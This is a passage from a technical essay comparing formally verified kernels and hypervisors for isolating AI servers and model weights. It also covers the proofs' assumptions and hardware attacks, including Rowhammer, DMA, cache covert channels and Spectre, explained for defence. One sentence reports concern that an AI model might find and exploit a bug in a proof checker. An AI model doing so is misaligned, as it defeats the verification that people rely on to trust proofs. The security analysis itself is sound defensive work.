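3. If one object refers to another, the second contains a reference that leads back to the first.

Suppose the region's capability has no children. Then by the second invariant, no capability to any object in the region exists, so by the first, those objects contain no references. By the third, no other object can refer to them, because the objects in the region would then need references back, so the memory is safe to reuse. The proof must also show that deletion preserves these three invariants and all the others.

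The proof linking the executable specification to the C code needed no separate invariants for the C code. It could rely on those already proved for the executable specification, which is a large part of why it is half as long.

### Bugs found by use and by proof

By the time the group began the C proof in earnest, students had used the kernel in several projects and developers were moving it to Intel processors. That work had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144.

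This comparison is a bit unfair to testing. People using the kernel for other purposes found the 16 bugs, and a test team trying to break it would surely have found more. Most of the 144 were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places that someone forgot to update. For example, the interrupt hardware returned 0xFF to mean "no interrupt", but one line of the kernel checked for zero instead. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues write that many such slips could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

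The earlier proof linking the two specifications had exposed the deeper mistakes. It led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these changes fixed errors in algorithms or design, such as a missing check on input from a user program. The rest made the proof easier.

### From C to machine code

The 2009 proof stopped at the C code and assumed that GCC, a compiler hundreds of thousands of lines long, would translate it correctly.

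The obvious alternative was CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof. When the group first tried it, the verified kernel crashed because their instructions to the linker, the tool that assembles the finished program, assumed things that only GCC guaranteed. A more basic problem was that CompCert's proof seems to apply only to programs that follow the rules of standard C, and kernels deliberately break those rules in a few places, for example by treating a number as a memory address.

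So in 2013 they checked the compiler's output instead of the compiler. One tool turned each function of the binary into a mathematical description, using a model of the Arm instruction set that other researchers had tested extensively against real chips. Other tools put that description and the corresponding C function into a common form. They then used two SMT solvers, programs that automatically decide whether certain logical formulas can be true, to try to show that the machine code refines the C. Loops needed an extra argument by induction.

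This worked for every C function in the original proof, provided GCC used a mild level of optimization. At the usual, stronger level, it had succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by 2014. Staying at the milder level typically made kernel calls 15 to 25 percent slower. The result also depends on the new tool and the two solvers being correct. They are much larger than Isabelle's proof checker, but there is still much less to trust than in an entire compiler.

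### Integrity and confidentiality

A correct kernel can still have an unwise specification, so the group went on to prove security properties of the abstract specification itself, starting with integrity. *seL4 enforces integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) uses the running example of a device that connects one terminal to several networks of different classification levels.

Their policy is a graph in which each group of threads and objects has a label, and arrows show what authority one label has over another, such as reading, writing or sending messages. The integrity theorem covers a single step. If the current capabilities are within the policy, a kernel call changes only what the policy allows the caller to change. A companion theorem, authority confinement, establishes that the capabilities are still within the policy afterwards, so the integrity theorem applies to every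 later step too.

Confinement holds only under some policies. For instance, an untrusted program must have no authority to pass capabilities to a program with a different label. The two proofs took only 10,500 lines, a twentieth of the 2009 total, because refinement extended results about the specification to the C code. An unauthorized write would be visible in a single behavior, so if no behavior of the specification contains such a write, no behavior of the code can.

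Confidentiality doesn't carry down so easily, because it compares different runs. Klein and colleagues illustrate this with a specification that lets a public variable `v1` be either 0 or 1. A program might then set it using a secret variable, `v2`:

`if (v2) v1 = 0; else v1 = 1;`

| Secret `v2` | Values of `v1` the specification allows | Value the program produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
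| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

In each row, the program does something the specification allows, so it is a valid refinement. The specification allows the same set of results whatever the secret is, so an observer would learn nothing from it. But the program picks a different result from that set for each secret, so anyone who can see `v1` can work out the secret.

This is why Murray and colleagues had to settle the open choices in seL4's specification. Once the specification allows exactly one visible result in each situation, the code must produce that result, and noninterference carries over from the specification to the code. They also kept the older, looser specification because it is easier to work with for other purposes and allows different schedulers later.

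The theorem holds only if the system is set up in certain ways. All interrupts except the timer's must be off, so a network driver has to keep checking its card for new data. Confidentiality also holds only between domains, which are groups of threads with their own slots in a fixed schedule. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* makes clear that threads in the same domain get no such guarantee.

### What is proved in late 2026

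seL4 is verified only in particular configurations, each combining a processor type with a choice of features. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists them. Since the Foundation compiled that list, Proofcraft (2026), a company started by leaders of the original verification, has announced two major additions. In June it finished the functional correctness proof for the mixed-criticality version of seL4 on RISC-V processors, and in August it finished the confidentiality proof for seL4 on 64-bit Arm.

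| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Hypervisor mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, August 2026 | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Yes, June 2026 | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes, without the fast path | No | No | No |

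Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, claims binary correctness for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V in *The seL4 verification project*. On 64-bit Arm and x86, users still have to trust the compiler.

The mixed-criticality version lets the kernel cap each thread's processor time. In Heiser's example, a network driver may use 2 microseconds in every 10, so a flood of packets can't take more than a fifth of the processor from more important work. A data center would want this for its monitoring software. But the security proofs don't yet cover this version, so no one can yet run a kernel with both proven time limits and proven confidentiality. Proofcraft's next step is to carry the functional correctness proof over to 64-bit Arm.

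Real-time guarantees also require a limit on how long the kernel's own operations take. Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, explains that the original timing analysis became unusable around 2017, when its main tool had no maintainer and nobody had reliable instruction timings. Sillitoe revives the analysis for 64-bit RISC-V.

A smaller change this year makes the confidentiality proof more practical. Until recently, developers had to compile the domain schedule into the kernel, so it could not change while the machine ran. The release notes for *seL4 15.0.0* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2026) list a new way to set the schedule while the system is running. Proofcraft, which proved the change correct, gives the example of a machine that uses long time slots while its virtual machines start up and shorter ones afterwards, when they need to respond quickly.

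### What a server would need

An AI server needs a 64-bit processor with many cores, hypervisor mode to run Linux and its drivers in virtual machines, and an IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device such as a GPU can read and write. Protecting the model weights also requires proofs of integrity and confidentiality. No seL4 configuration has proofs that cover all of these requirements.

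Most servers use x86 processors, and x86 has the weakest proofs of the three 64-bit families. According to Sillitoe's timeline, seL4 has had a functional correctness proof for x86 since 2018 but still has no security proofs for it. The x86 hypervisor mode is unverified.

64-bit Arm is much closer, with all three proofs and hypervisor mode. However, the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists only development boards and embedded chips for Arm, such as the Raspberry Pi and Nvidia's Jetson modules, so someone would have to adapt both the kernel and its proof to a server processor. None of the verified configurations covers the IOMMU.

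The proofs also cover only a single core on every processor type, while a server may have a hundred or more. seL4 has a multicore version, but it is unverified, and developers have found bugs in it and in the x86 hypervisor code. Verifying it is hard because two cores can be in the kernel at once, and either can change shared data between any two steps of the other. The designers kept interrupts off to avoid the same kind of interference.

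The multicore approach closest to a proof runs a separate single-core copy of seL4 on each core and divides memory and devices among the copies at startup. Von Tessin proposed it in *Towards High-Assurance Multiprocessor Virtualisation*. Each copy behaves as the existing proof describes as long as no other copy writes to its memory, which is the main new thing to prove. Lewis (2024) presented a staged plan that would let people use several cores early and gain stronger guarantees over time. Proofcraft reported progress on the proof in April 2026 but has not announced its completion.

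This design suits a server that gives each customer or job its own fixed set of cores. It is much less suited to a server that constantly moves work between cores, because every move crosses from one kernel to another. Riverside Research, a US nonprofit that works on national security, presented a different design at the seL4 Summit in September 2026, in which one kernel serves several x86 cores. It is a proof of concept with three basic functions working.

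## Choosing among verified kernels and hypervisors

Other groups have proved properties of many-core machines and existing Linux systems that seL4's proofs don't cover, but each group gave up something, such as a familiar interface, speed on many cores or a proof of the whole system. The right choice therefore depends on what the machine is for.

### Letting a solver do the proving

seL4's developers wrote their proofs by hand. An SMT solver can do some of that work by searching for a counterexample. For the memory check from the first section, the question to the solver would be:

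`find start, length such that allowed(start, length) is true and start + length > LIMIT`

The sum here is exact, so it never wraps around. For the faulty one-line version, the solver would return a pair such as a start of 2⁶⁴ − 8 and a length of 16. It would report that no such pair exists for the repaired version, which proves the function safe for every input.

In *Hyperkernel*, Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017) used the solver Z3 to verify a small kernel. Z3 searched for any case in which a kernel call disagreed with its specification, and it checked 50 system calls and other handlers this way. People still had to write the specifications, but not the proofs.

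The method works only if the question is finite. A tool can write out a loop that runs at most 16 times as 16 copies of its body, but it can't do that for a loop with no limit. Nelson and colleagues therefore allowed no unbounded loops or recursion in the kernel, which moved some work from the kernel to programs. When a program opens a file on an ordinary system, the kernel searches for an unused number to identify it. Under Hyperkernel, the program must propose the number, and the kernel only checks it.

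The review *Hyperkernel* (2018) points out that some common calls are hard to make finite, including `fork`, which copies a running program. The proof covers only an intermediate form that the compiler produces between C and machine code, not the C source or the final binary. Hyperkernel remains a research prototype for a single processor core, though UNSAT's *Hyperkernel* page lists several later verification tools that reuse its verifier.

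*Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires some manual work in exchange for a more conventional design. It presents a Rust microkernel proved functionally correct with Verus, a tool that translates annotated Rust code into queries for the Z3 solver. For each function, the programmer states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards, then adds hints where Z3 can't complete the proof without them. For example, the specification for mapping memory requires that every address in the requested range gets its own page, that those pages were free, and that nothing else in the kernel changes.

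Solvers are bad at induction, which is a problem for data structures that can grow without limit. Atmosphere keeps its containers, which are isolated groups of programs, in a tree:

`Root → A → B → C`
`path(B) = [Root, A]`
`path(C) = [Root, A, B]`

Chen and colleagues wrote one rule that covers every ancestor of a container: for any position `d` on the container's path, the first `d` entries are the path of the container at position `d`. For example, counting from zero, position 2 on C's path holds B, so the first two entries of C's path are B's path. The solver can check this in one step. With the more natural rule, that a container's path is its parent's path plus the parent, the solver would have to apply the rule repeatedly, to a tree of unknown depth, to prove anything about a distant ancestor.

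The kernel has 6,000 lines of code, 14,300 lines of specification, and 5,800 lines of hints and proofs. Verification took 1.5 person-years, and unverified parts, such as startup code and drivers, took another person-year. Checking the whole proof takes less than 20 seconds on a laptop, which is faster than compiling the kernel, so a programmer can rerun it after every edit.

In Atmosphere, a parent can take memory back from a child container only by shutting the child down, and each kernel object occupies at least one 4-kilobyte page. Only one core can run kernel code at a time.

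Chen and colleagues also proved noninterference for one arrangement of containers. Two untrusted containers can't affect each other, but both can communicate with a third, V, which the group also verified. V has the same position as Gate in the earlier mailbox example, but its task is much easier because it only has to avoid passing one side's memory to the other, which is simple to specify, while Gate would have to evaluate a language model's answers.

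### A small verified core under a large hypervisor

A cloud company can't easily replace KVM, Linux's hypervisor, with a new microkernel, because its customers depend on KVM's features and drivers. KVM and the Linux code it relies on total more than two million lines. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li et al., 2021) shows how to prove security properties of this system without verifying most of its code.

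The method relies on processor support for virtual machines. A guest's operating system works with what look like physical memory addresses, but the processor translates each one again, using a table that the hypervisor controls. If guest A's table has no entry for a page, A can't reach that page, whatever software A runs. Memory isolation therefore depends mainly on what can change those tables.

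SeKVM is a modified version of KVM in which only a small core, called KCore, can change the page tables that control access to guest memory. KCore runs at the processor's hypervisor level. The rest of the hypervisor, including the Linux host kernel, runs with fewer privileges in a part called KServ. Linux still emulates devices and supplies the drivers, but it has to go through KCore for anything that touches a guest's private data. KCore has 3,800 lines of code, and its proofs took two person-years in the proof assistant Rocq, then named Coq.

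SeKVM would limit the damage from an attack like the Vercel escape described earlier. On an ordinary server, an attacker who controls Linux's networking code controls the host. On SeKVM, that attacker would control KServ and could read any unencrypted data guests send through it, but could not read the guests' private memory.

Guests need to send some data through Linux, so the system can't satisfy plain noninterference. For their proof, Li and colleagues replaced each intentional release, such as an encrypted network packet, with a number that doesn't depend on any other guest's behavior. They proved that no other information flows out. The proof assumes that guests don't give away their own secrets and doesn't cover a guest that an attacker has already broken into.

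Most of the bugs that verification uncovered in KCore were found during the noninterference proofs. These bugs existed because the specification was insecure, even though the code met it.

SeKVM runs on Arm processors and keeps most of KVM's commonly used features, including support for unmodified multicore guests and for giving guests direct control of devices behind an IOMMU. Li and colleagues report only modest slowdowns on real applications. They exclude timing and other side channels, and they claim confidentiality and integrity but not availability, so an attacker who controls Linux could still refuse to run a guest.

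### What Amazon and Google have shown

Amazon now uses the same basic design in its cloud. Its Nitro Isolation Engine runs beneath the existing hypervisor, which can no longer access guests directly and must request from the engine every operation that touches a guest's state. The engine went into general use in June 2026 with Graviton5, Amazon's 192-core Arm processor. InfoQ (2026) reported that this was the first formally verified hypervisor isolation in production at a major public cloud.

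Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes how engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust and defined that language precisely in Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4. Each function has a contract, and they proved that the function always finishes and leaves the system in a state the contract allows. For example, if a virtual processor tries to switch itself on, the contract requires the engine to return an "already on" error and change nothing else, since the processor must already be on to make the request.

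A separate proof covers confidentiality, using a step condition like those in the unwinding theorem. Among other things, the engine must scrub a guest's memory before anyone else gets it, so the decryption key left in a page in the earlier example would be erased.

Amazon's first announcements made the proof sound more complete than it is. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, told other researchers that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations". The models and proofs grew from the 260,000 lines Mulligan reported to 330,000 by the launch, but Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, limits the coverage at launch to the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues add power management, some utility calls and part of the handling of memory faults to that list, and say that proofs for the virtual interrupt controller and for PCI devices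 are still to come. Servers normally connect to their GPUs through PCI, so the lack of PCI proofs is a serious gap for AI.

Outsiders can't yet check all of the Nitro Isolation Engine's code and proofs either. In January, InfoQ reported that Amazon would let customers review them, but at the launch Saidi still described opening them to third parties as a plan. Amazon has released its general proof library, AutoCorrode, and a white paper on the engine. *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026), a conference tutorial, let researchers work through examples from the proof. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) also cites an independent review by the security firm NCC Group, but that review dates from 2023, three years before the engine's launch. The academic projects are more open. For example, CertiKOS, a verified kernel from Yale, comes with proof files and instructions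 for compiling them.

Google's protected KVM (pKVM) has a similar structure to SeKVM and has been part of Android since version 13. Its small core keeps guests and the Android kernel out of each other's memory. The most detailed published work on pKVM uses testing rather than proof, although people sometimes list it with the verified hypervisors. *Ghost in the Android Shell* (Memarian, Simner and colleagues, 2025) specifies pKVM's behavior in ordinary C. After each call, a test version of pKVM computes the expected state and compares it with the actual one.

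The specification work took about one person-year, compared with roughly 30 to develop pKVM. The team found five bugs, including one that let a malicious Android kernel overwrite memory with zeros. They found one of the five by running the specification and the other four while reading the code closely enough to write the specification. Random testing, at about 200,000 calls an hour, exposed nine mistakes in the specification.

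Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that this gives less assurance than a proof, but argue that ordinary programmers could do it using their existing tools, on code that wasn't designed for verification. Both pKVM and the specification are open source. Android uses pKVM, but the Linux kernel documentation page *Protected KVM (pKVM)* still labels the version in standard Linux experimental.

Some commercial kernels for aircraft and military equipment have high Common Criteria grades. The top grade, EAL7, is officially titled "formally verified design and tested". That title refers to a verified design, so a buyer should check whether the proof also covers the code. The proofs for Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B, certified at EAL6+ in 2008, are about a mathematical model, which people compared with the code by hand.

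### Why many cores make proofs hard

Suppose two programs request memory at the same moment on different cores. Core 0 reads that page 7 is the next free page. Before it can mark the page as taken, core 1 reads the same thing. Both cores hand out page 7, so two programs that should be isolated now share memory, even though the same code would have been correct on a single core.

A proof has to rule this out for every possible order of the cores' steps. If two cores take 20 steps each, there are about 138 billion orders.

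Atmosphere uses one big lock to avoid most of the problem. A core has to hold the lock to run kernel code, so the page 7 mistake can't happen, but cores have to wait for each other. If every core needed the kernel for 2 percent of its time, the lock would be fully occupied at 50 cores. A 192-core processor would need nearly four times the lock time available.

CertiKOS uses many smaller locks, each protecting one part of the kernel, so two cores can work in different parts at once. Gu, Shao and colleagues introduced the design in *CertiKOS* (2016). *CertiKOS* (2017), a conference talk, describes the kernel's proof of functional correctness as the first for a complete, general-purpose concurrent kernel with this kind of locking. The kernel has 6,500 lines of C and x86 assembly and runs on standard multicore machines. Li and colleagues put the effort at three person-years.

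To keep the proof manageable, Gu and colleagues split the code into more than 30 layers, each adding one feature. A low layer might implement a lock, the next a queue that uses the lock, and the next a scheduler that uses the queue. Once they have proved that the queue's code meets its specification, they can prove the scheduler correct using that short specification instead of the queue's code.

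Each proof models the kernel from the perspective of a single core. The other cores appear only as an unknown environment that may change shared data at certain points, within agreed rules. One rule might be that no core changes the queue without holding its lock. The environment then can't change the queue while this core holds the lock, so the proof can treat everything the core does to the queue during that time as one uninterrupted step. The argument holds for any environment that follows the rules, so there is no need to check each of the 138 billion orders. The proof must also show that every core follows the rules.

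Li and colleagues found a case where this reasoning isn't enough, because one part of the hardware ignores locks. The processor reads the memory translation tables whenever a program uses memory, even while the hypervisor is in the middle of changing them. Suppose the hypervisor takes the lock on a guest's table and makes two writes:

`guest page 40 → physical page 8   (another customer's data)`
`guest page 40 → physical page 7   (the intended page)`

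The table is correct when the hypervisor releases the lock. If a proof treats the locked section as one step, it covers only that final table, and the code passes. But if the guest is also running on a second core, it can read page 8 between the two writes. According to Li and colleagues, CertiKOS's model leaves out this hardware behavior, so its method would have treated this code and a correct version as equivalent.

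To solve this, they logged every write that another core might observe and forbade the proof from merging several such writes into one step. The code above then fails, because its log has an entry the specification doesn't allow. A second paper, *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor*, extends the proofs to a more realistic model of multiprocessor memory hardware. Li and colleagues use this more detailed model only for the lowest layers of code, which control that hardware, and simpler models for the layers above.

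Atmosphere needs some of this too, since its big lock doesn't stop the hardware from reading page tables. Chen and colleagues treat each write to a table as its own step and prove that no step changes more than one entry in the resulting map of memory. The pKVM tests compare states when a core takes or releases a lock, so they can miss a mistake that exists only in between.

Mulligan says that Amazon used Verus and another proof system, Iris, to verify the Nitro Isolation Engine's locks and other basic tools for coordinating cores. Amazon Science left the explanation of how the main proof handles concurrent code for a later article. That should be one of an outside reviewer's first questions about a 192-core machine.

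### Proving only memory safety

All these projects verified small amounts of code. An alternative is to guarantee only memory safety, but for a much larger system, usually by writing it in Rust. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data and rejects code that might use the data after its memory has been freed. Kernels sometimes need operations that the compiler can't check, such as writing to a device's control registers, and programmers must mark such code as "unsafe".

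*Asterinas* (2025) presents a kernel that can run Linux programs and is written entirely in Rust. A small framework contains all the unsafe code, and the rest of the kernel must use it for any unsafe operation. If the framework is sound, a bug in a file system or network protocol can't corrupt memory. The design lacks a microkernel's separation between components, since they all run with full privileges, but it keeps compatibility with existing software.

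Linux is far from being formally verified. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* counts more than 90,000 lines of Rust in the kernel, or about 0.2 percent of the total. Some of that code reads data from untrusted programs and devices, a common source of kernel vulnerabilities. The company set out to prove properties of the Rust code without changing it, and reports a first theorem, checked in Lean, with caveats.

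Memory safety would still be a large improvement on what most servers run. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Fisher compared today's software to a house with its doors and windows wide open, and said the aim should be to close and lock them rather than make the house impossible to enter.

Memory safety, though, does not ensure that an isolation layer keeps customers' data separate, which is its main requirement. A memory-safe hypervisor could give one customer's page to another because a programmer forgot to check who owned it, even if every read and write stayed within bounds. Memory-safe code can also contain concurrency bugs. *Converos* describes checking formal models of 12 important concurrent modules in a Rust kernel. The work took four person-months and found 20 bugs, whose effects included deadlocks, in which parts of the kernel wait for each other forever, and crashes of the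 whole kernel.

Developers can start with a memory-safe kernel and prove stronger properties one component at a time. *KVerus* (2026) presents a system that automatically generates Verus proofs for Rust code, and some of its proofs have been accepted into CortenMM, a verified memory manager.

### The systems compared

| System | What was proved | Code | Reported effort | Processor and cores | Main sacrifice |
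| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4 | Functional correctness; integrity and confidentiality in some configurations | About 10,000 lines of C | 11 person-years, plus 9 on tools | Arm, RISC-V, x86; one core | No proof for many cores |
| CertiKOS | Functional correctness with many locks | 6,500 lines of C and assembly | 3 person-years | x86; many cores | Ignores hardware reading shared page tables |
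| Hyperkernel | Functional correctness of the compiler's intermediate code | 50 system calls and other handlers | No hand-written proofs | x86; one core | Every operation must be finite |
| SeKVM | Functional correctness of the core; confidentiality and integrity of guests | 3,800 lines of C and assembly | 2 person-years | Arm; many cores | No promise of availability |
| Atmosphere | Functional correctness; noninterference for one arrangement | 6,000 lines of Rust | 1.5 person-years on verification | x86; many cores | One core in the kernel at a time |
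| Nitro Isolation Engine | Functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity for the main virtual machine calls | Rust, with 330,000 lines of models and proofs | — | Arm; 192 cores | Device and interrupt handling not yet proved |
| pKVM | Nothing; tested against a specification | 11,000 lines of C | 1 person-year | Arm; many cores | No proof |

The effort figures are only a rough guide because later projects had better tools, could learn from seL4, and proved different things. SeKVM's two person-years, for example, went into a proof about a core that leaves scheduling and most device work to Linux.

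### Three machines, three choices

Suppose an engineer needs a controller for a data center's cooling pumps. It has one core, a few drivers and a network connection, and it must keep working however much traffic arrives. seL4 fits well, because its lack of a multicore proof doesn't matter on a single core. The engineer should probably use the mixed-criticality version on RISC-V, which can cap the network driver's processor time. That version has no confidentiality proof, but a pump controller has few secrets. If the device also held encryption keys, the ordinary version on 64-bit Arm would be better, but the engineer would have to limit the driver's processor time some other way. A memory-safe kernel would be easier to program for, but a logic error anywhere in it could let the network code change the pump speed.

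A multi-tenant cloud host runs unmodified operating systems for many customers, on a hundred cores or more, and creates and destroys virtual machines all day. The proofs of seL4 and Hyperkernel cover only a single core, which rules them out, and Atmosphere's big lock would probably become a bottleneck. For a customer who can use Arm, a rented Graviton5 machine is the best choice, since the Nitro Isolation Engine is the only one of these verified systems already in commercial use for this purpose. A company building its own cloud could follow SeKVM's design, but would have to turn research code into a product and keep the proof up to date as Linux changes.

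Either way, the operator has to deal with side channels separately. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says customers never use the same processor core at the same time, though some smaller virtual machines can use the same parts of the last-level cache at different times.

The third machine is a server dedicated to running one company's model on GPUs. It looks easier to secure than the cloud host because it has only a few partitions, they rarely change, and each can keep its own cores. The hard part is giving one partition direct control of the GPUs while using the IOMMU to stop them from reading other partitions' memory. None of the systems in the table is ready for this. Amazon hasn't finished its proofs for PCI devices, and seL4's verified configurations leave out the IOMMU.

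SeKVM is the closest match among the systems with security proofs, since it supports many cores and directly assigned devices. Atmosphere is also worth considering because it supports IOMMUs and runs on x86, and its big kernel lock should matter less on a server whose programs seldom call the kernel. Both would need a lot of engineering before anyone trusted them with valuable model weights.

A company that needs the server now could use confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts guests' memory. Some GPUs also support it. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version that keeps the model encrypted until the hardware supplies attestation, signed evidence of which software is running. NVIDIA warns that this doesn't protect against flaws in the application or stop the operator from shutting it down. I would still choose it over waiting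 for a verified hypervisor, and add the verified layer once its proofs cover the GPU's connection to memory.

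## Checking what a proof leaves out

A kernel proof shows that the kernel gives a certain guarantee if certain assumptions hold. If an assumption is false on some machine, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that machine. Someone auditing a "verified" server should therefore spend most of their time on the assumptions. This is fairly easy to start for seL4, because its *What the Proofs Assume* lists them in plain language.

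### Assembly, caches and boot code

The Arm version of seL4 contains about 340 lines of hand-written assembly (processor instructions), and versions for other processors have a similar amount. This code runs mainly when a program enters or leaves the kernel. The proofs assume it is correct, so no proof about the C code would catch a mistake in it. For example, the code that returns from the kernel might fail to reload one register, a slot inside the processor that holds a single number. The next program would then find the previous program's number there, which might be part of an encryption key.

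The assembly also manages the processor's caches, small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. One of them, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), stores which physical page each address refers to. Suppose the kernel takes physical page 7 from a web service and gives it to the model. The kernel removes the page from the web service's table, as the specification requires, but a bug leaves the old entry in the TLB. The processor keeps using that entry, so the web service can read the model's memory.

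The proofs start from a kernel that is already in memory and in a consistent initial state, which about 1,200 lines of boot code have to produce. If an invariant is false at that point, the proofs establish nothing about later states. A bug in the boot code that gave the first program access to the kernel's memory, for example, would undermine every theorem.

These gaps amount to roughly 1,500 lines of code, few enough for experts to read closely. seL4's developers have reviewed the low-level parts by hand and proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against an executable specification. Other research groups have verified assembly and low-level hardware management. Combining these proofs in one framework is still a research problem.

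The assumption about virtual memory is easier to miss. The kernel's reads and writes also go through translation tables, so a bad table could change what the kernel reads. The developers worked out which conditions would prevent this and proved that the kernel meets them. Isabelle checked those proofs, but it can't check whether the developers thought of every condition.

An auditor also has to trust the proof checker. seL4's developers consider an error there very unlikely and advise people to worry about the other assumptions first. They gave that advice when people wrote the proofs. Keles notes that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider the possibility that an AI model found and exploited a bug in the checker. A tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate such proofs.

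### Faulty hardware

The proofs assume that the processor and memory stay within their operating limits, work as the formal model predicts, and have not been tampered with. An attacker can break these assumptions, and so can a cosmic ray that changes one bit of memory.

In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of a memory chip so often that the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighboring rows. Suppose the web service's translation table points to physical page 7, which is 0111 in binary. If the attacker flips the second bit, the entry becomes 0011, and the web service can now read page 3, even if it belongs to another program. The kernel didn't make this change, so its code still meets its specification.

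Rowhammer is a current problem for AI hardware. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes two attacks on Nvidia graphics cards, GDDRHammer and GeForge. GeForge corrupts the card's memory, uses that to access the host's memory, and takes full control of the host machine. Error-correcting memory makes these attacks harder by repairing single flipped bits, and an IOMMU should limit how much of the host a hijacked card can reach.

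### Devices that write to memory

Many devices use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read and write memory without going through the processor. For example, a driver tells a disk controller where to put data, and the controller writes it there. The kernel's translation tables don't apply to the controller. A contributor to the seL4 mailing list pointed out that a program able to give the controller arbitrary addresses could write the disk's contents anywhere in physical memory, including over the kernel.

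The proofs therefore assume that DMA devices are absent or behave properly. The kernel can't enforce this by itself. Without an IOMMU, the driver is part of the trusted computing base, and seL4's developers say that someone must verify it for the proofs to still apply. With an IOMMU, the driver can do much less damage, but the code that sets up the IOMMU is outside every verified configuration of seL4. On a server, relying on that unverified code is the better choice, because the alternative is to trust a graphics driver with millions of lines of code.

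Some devices are easy to overlook because they are inside the main chip. Meier, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *seL4 as a CPU Driver* that seL4's hardware assumptions don't match real chips, which contain several extra processors running their own firmware. Their example is an embedded chip with a number of these processors and a manual of more than 8,000 pages. The manufacturer supplies the firmware for each processor as a file that outsiders can't easily inspect.

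Meier and colleagues are writing formal descriptions of how each processor on a chip can reach memory. For every region of memory, the description should establish either that a given processor can't reach it or that the system must trust that processor's software. An auditor can do a rough version of this by hand, listing every component on the board that can write to memory and checking what restricts its access.

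### A correct kernel with the wrong settings

The security proofs also depend on how the system is configured, an assumption that appears in seL4's file of known caveats but not in the main list of assumptions. If an engineer accidentally gives Network, the internet-facing partition in the earlier example, a capability to the memory of Weights, the kernel will let Network read the model, because a correct kernel must allow the access that a capability grants.

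Such mistakes are easy to make because most systems start up using code written by hand for that one system. Boyton built an alternative in *Secure architectures on a verified microkernel*. The engineer formally describes which components should exist and what each may access, and a verified program uses seL4's calls to create exactly that arrangement. Proofcraft has started a proof of system initialization for 64-bit Arm.

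Until that proof exists, an auditor should ask for a complete list of the capabilities each component holds after startup and compare it with the theorem's conditions. On seL4, these conditions include the rule that only the timer may interrupt the processor. A driver developer could easily break that rule while trying to make a network card faster.

### Timing channels

An operation can return the right answer and still leak information through the time it takes. Suppose Network and Weights take turns on one processor core, and malicious code inside Weights wants to send a secret to Network. Network first fills the cache with its own data. Weights then runs, and afterwards Network measures how long it takes to read its data again:

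`Weights reads a large buffer → Network's data has left the cache → slow → 1`
`Weights does nothing → Network's data is still in the cache → fast → 0`

Neither partition has touched the other's memory, and Network reads the same data in both histories. In the definition of noninterference, `view` contains that data but not the time the reads took, so it is the same for both histories and the proof succeeds. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) makes the same point about seL4's verification, which does not model time.

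Leaving caches out of the model was reasonable for other purposes. Manufacturers deliberately leave most details of how caches work out of processor manuals, so that they can keep improving the hardware and the same program can run on many chips.

The example above is a covert channel because the sender cooperates. In a side channel, the victim leaks information by accident. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a side-channel attack on the encryption program GnuPG. A spy program on a different core monitored one part of the cache that the two cores shared and detected activity there each time GnuPG squared a number. A long gap before the next squaring meant a 1 in the secret key, and a short gap meant a 0.

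Spectre, which researchers published in 2018, can turn honest code into a sender. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will go and runs ahead. If it guessed wrong, it discards the results. Consider this code, which checks a position supplied by an attacker:

`if (i < LIMIT) x = table[data[i]]`

The attacker first supplies many valid values of `i`, which trains the processor to predict that the check will succeed. Then the attacker supplies a value beyond the limit, at which a secret byte is stored. Suppose that byte is 83. The processor predicts that the check will succeed, reads the 83 and fetches entry 83 of `table`. A moment later the check fails and the processor discards `x`. But entry 83 is still in the cache, so an attacker who times reads of all 256 entries will find that entry 83 is faster to read than the others.

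A proof that this code never reads beyond the limit would be valid, because the read is not part of the program's official execution. The repaired memory check from the first section could leak in the same way.

### Time protection

Ge and colleagues proposed that operating systems should provide time protection, as they already provide memory protection. They define it as a set of mechanisms that together stop the activity of one security domain from affecting how fast another runs. Their design for seL4 has five requirements:

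1. When a core switches between domains, the kernel clears everything the core remembers, such as its small caches and its record of past guesses.
2. Each domain gets its own copy of the kernel, because shared kernel code leaves traces in the cache too.
3. The kernel uses the little data that its copies still share in a way that doesn't depend on secrets.
4. Clearing a cache takes longer when it holds more modified data, so the kernel always waits for the longest possible time.
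5. While one domain runs, interrupts that belong to another stay off.

Clearing a large cache at every switch would be slow, so the kernel divides it by "page coloring". A cache uses part of a memory address to decide where to keep the data, and the kernel controls some of that part when it chooses physical pages. It can therefore give each domain pages that go to different areas of the cache. The number of separate areas, or colors, is

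`colors = cache size / (ways × page size)`

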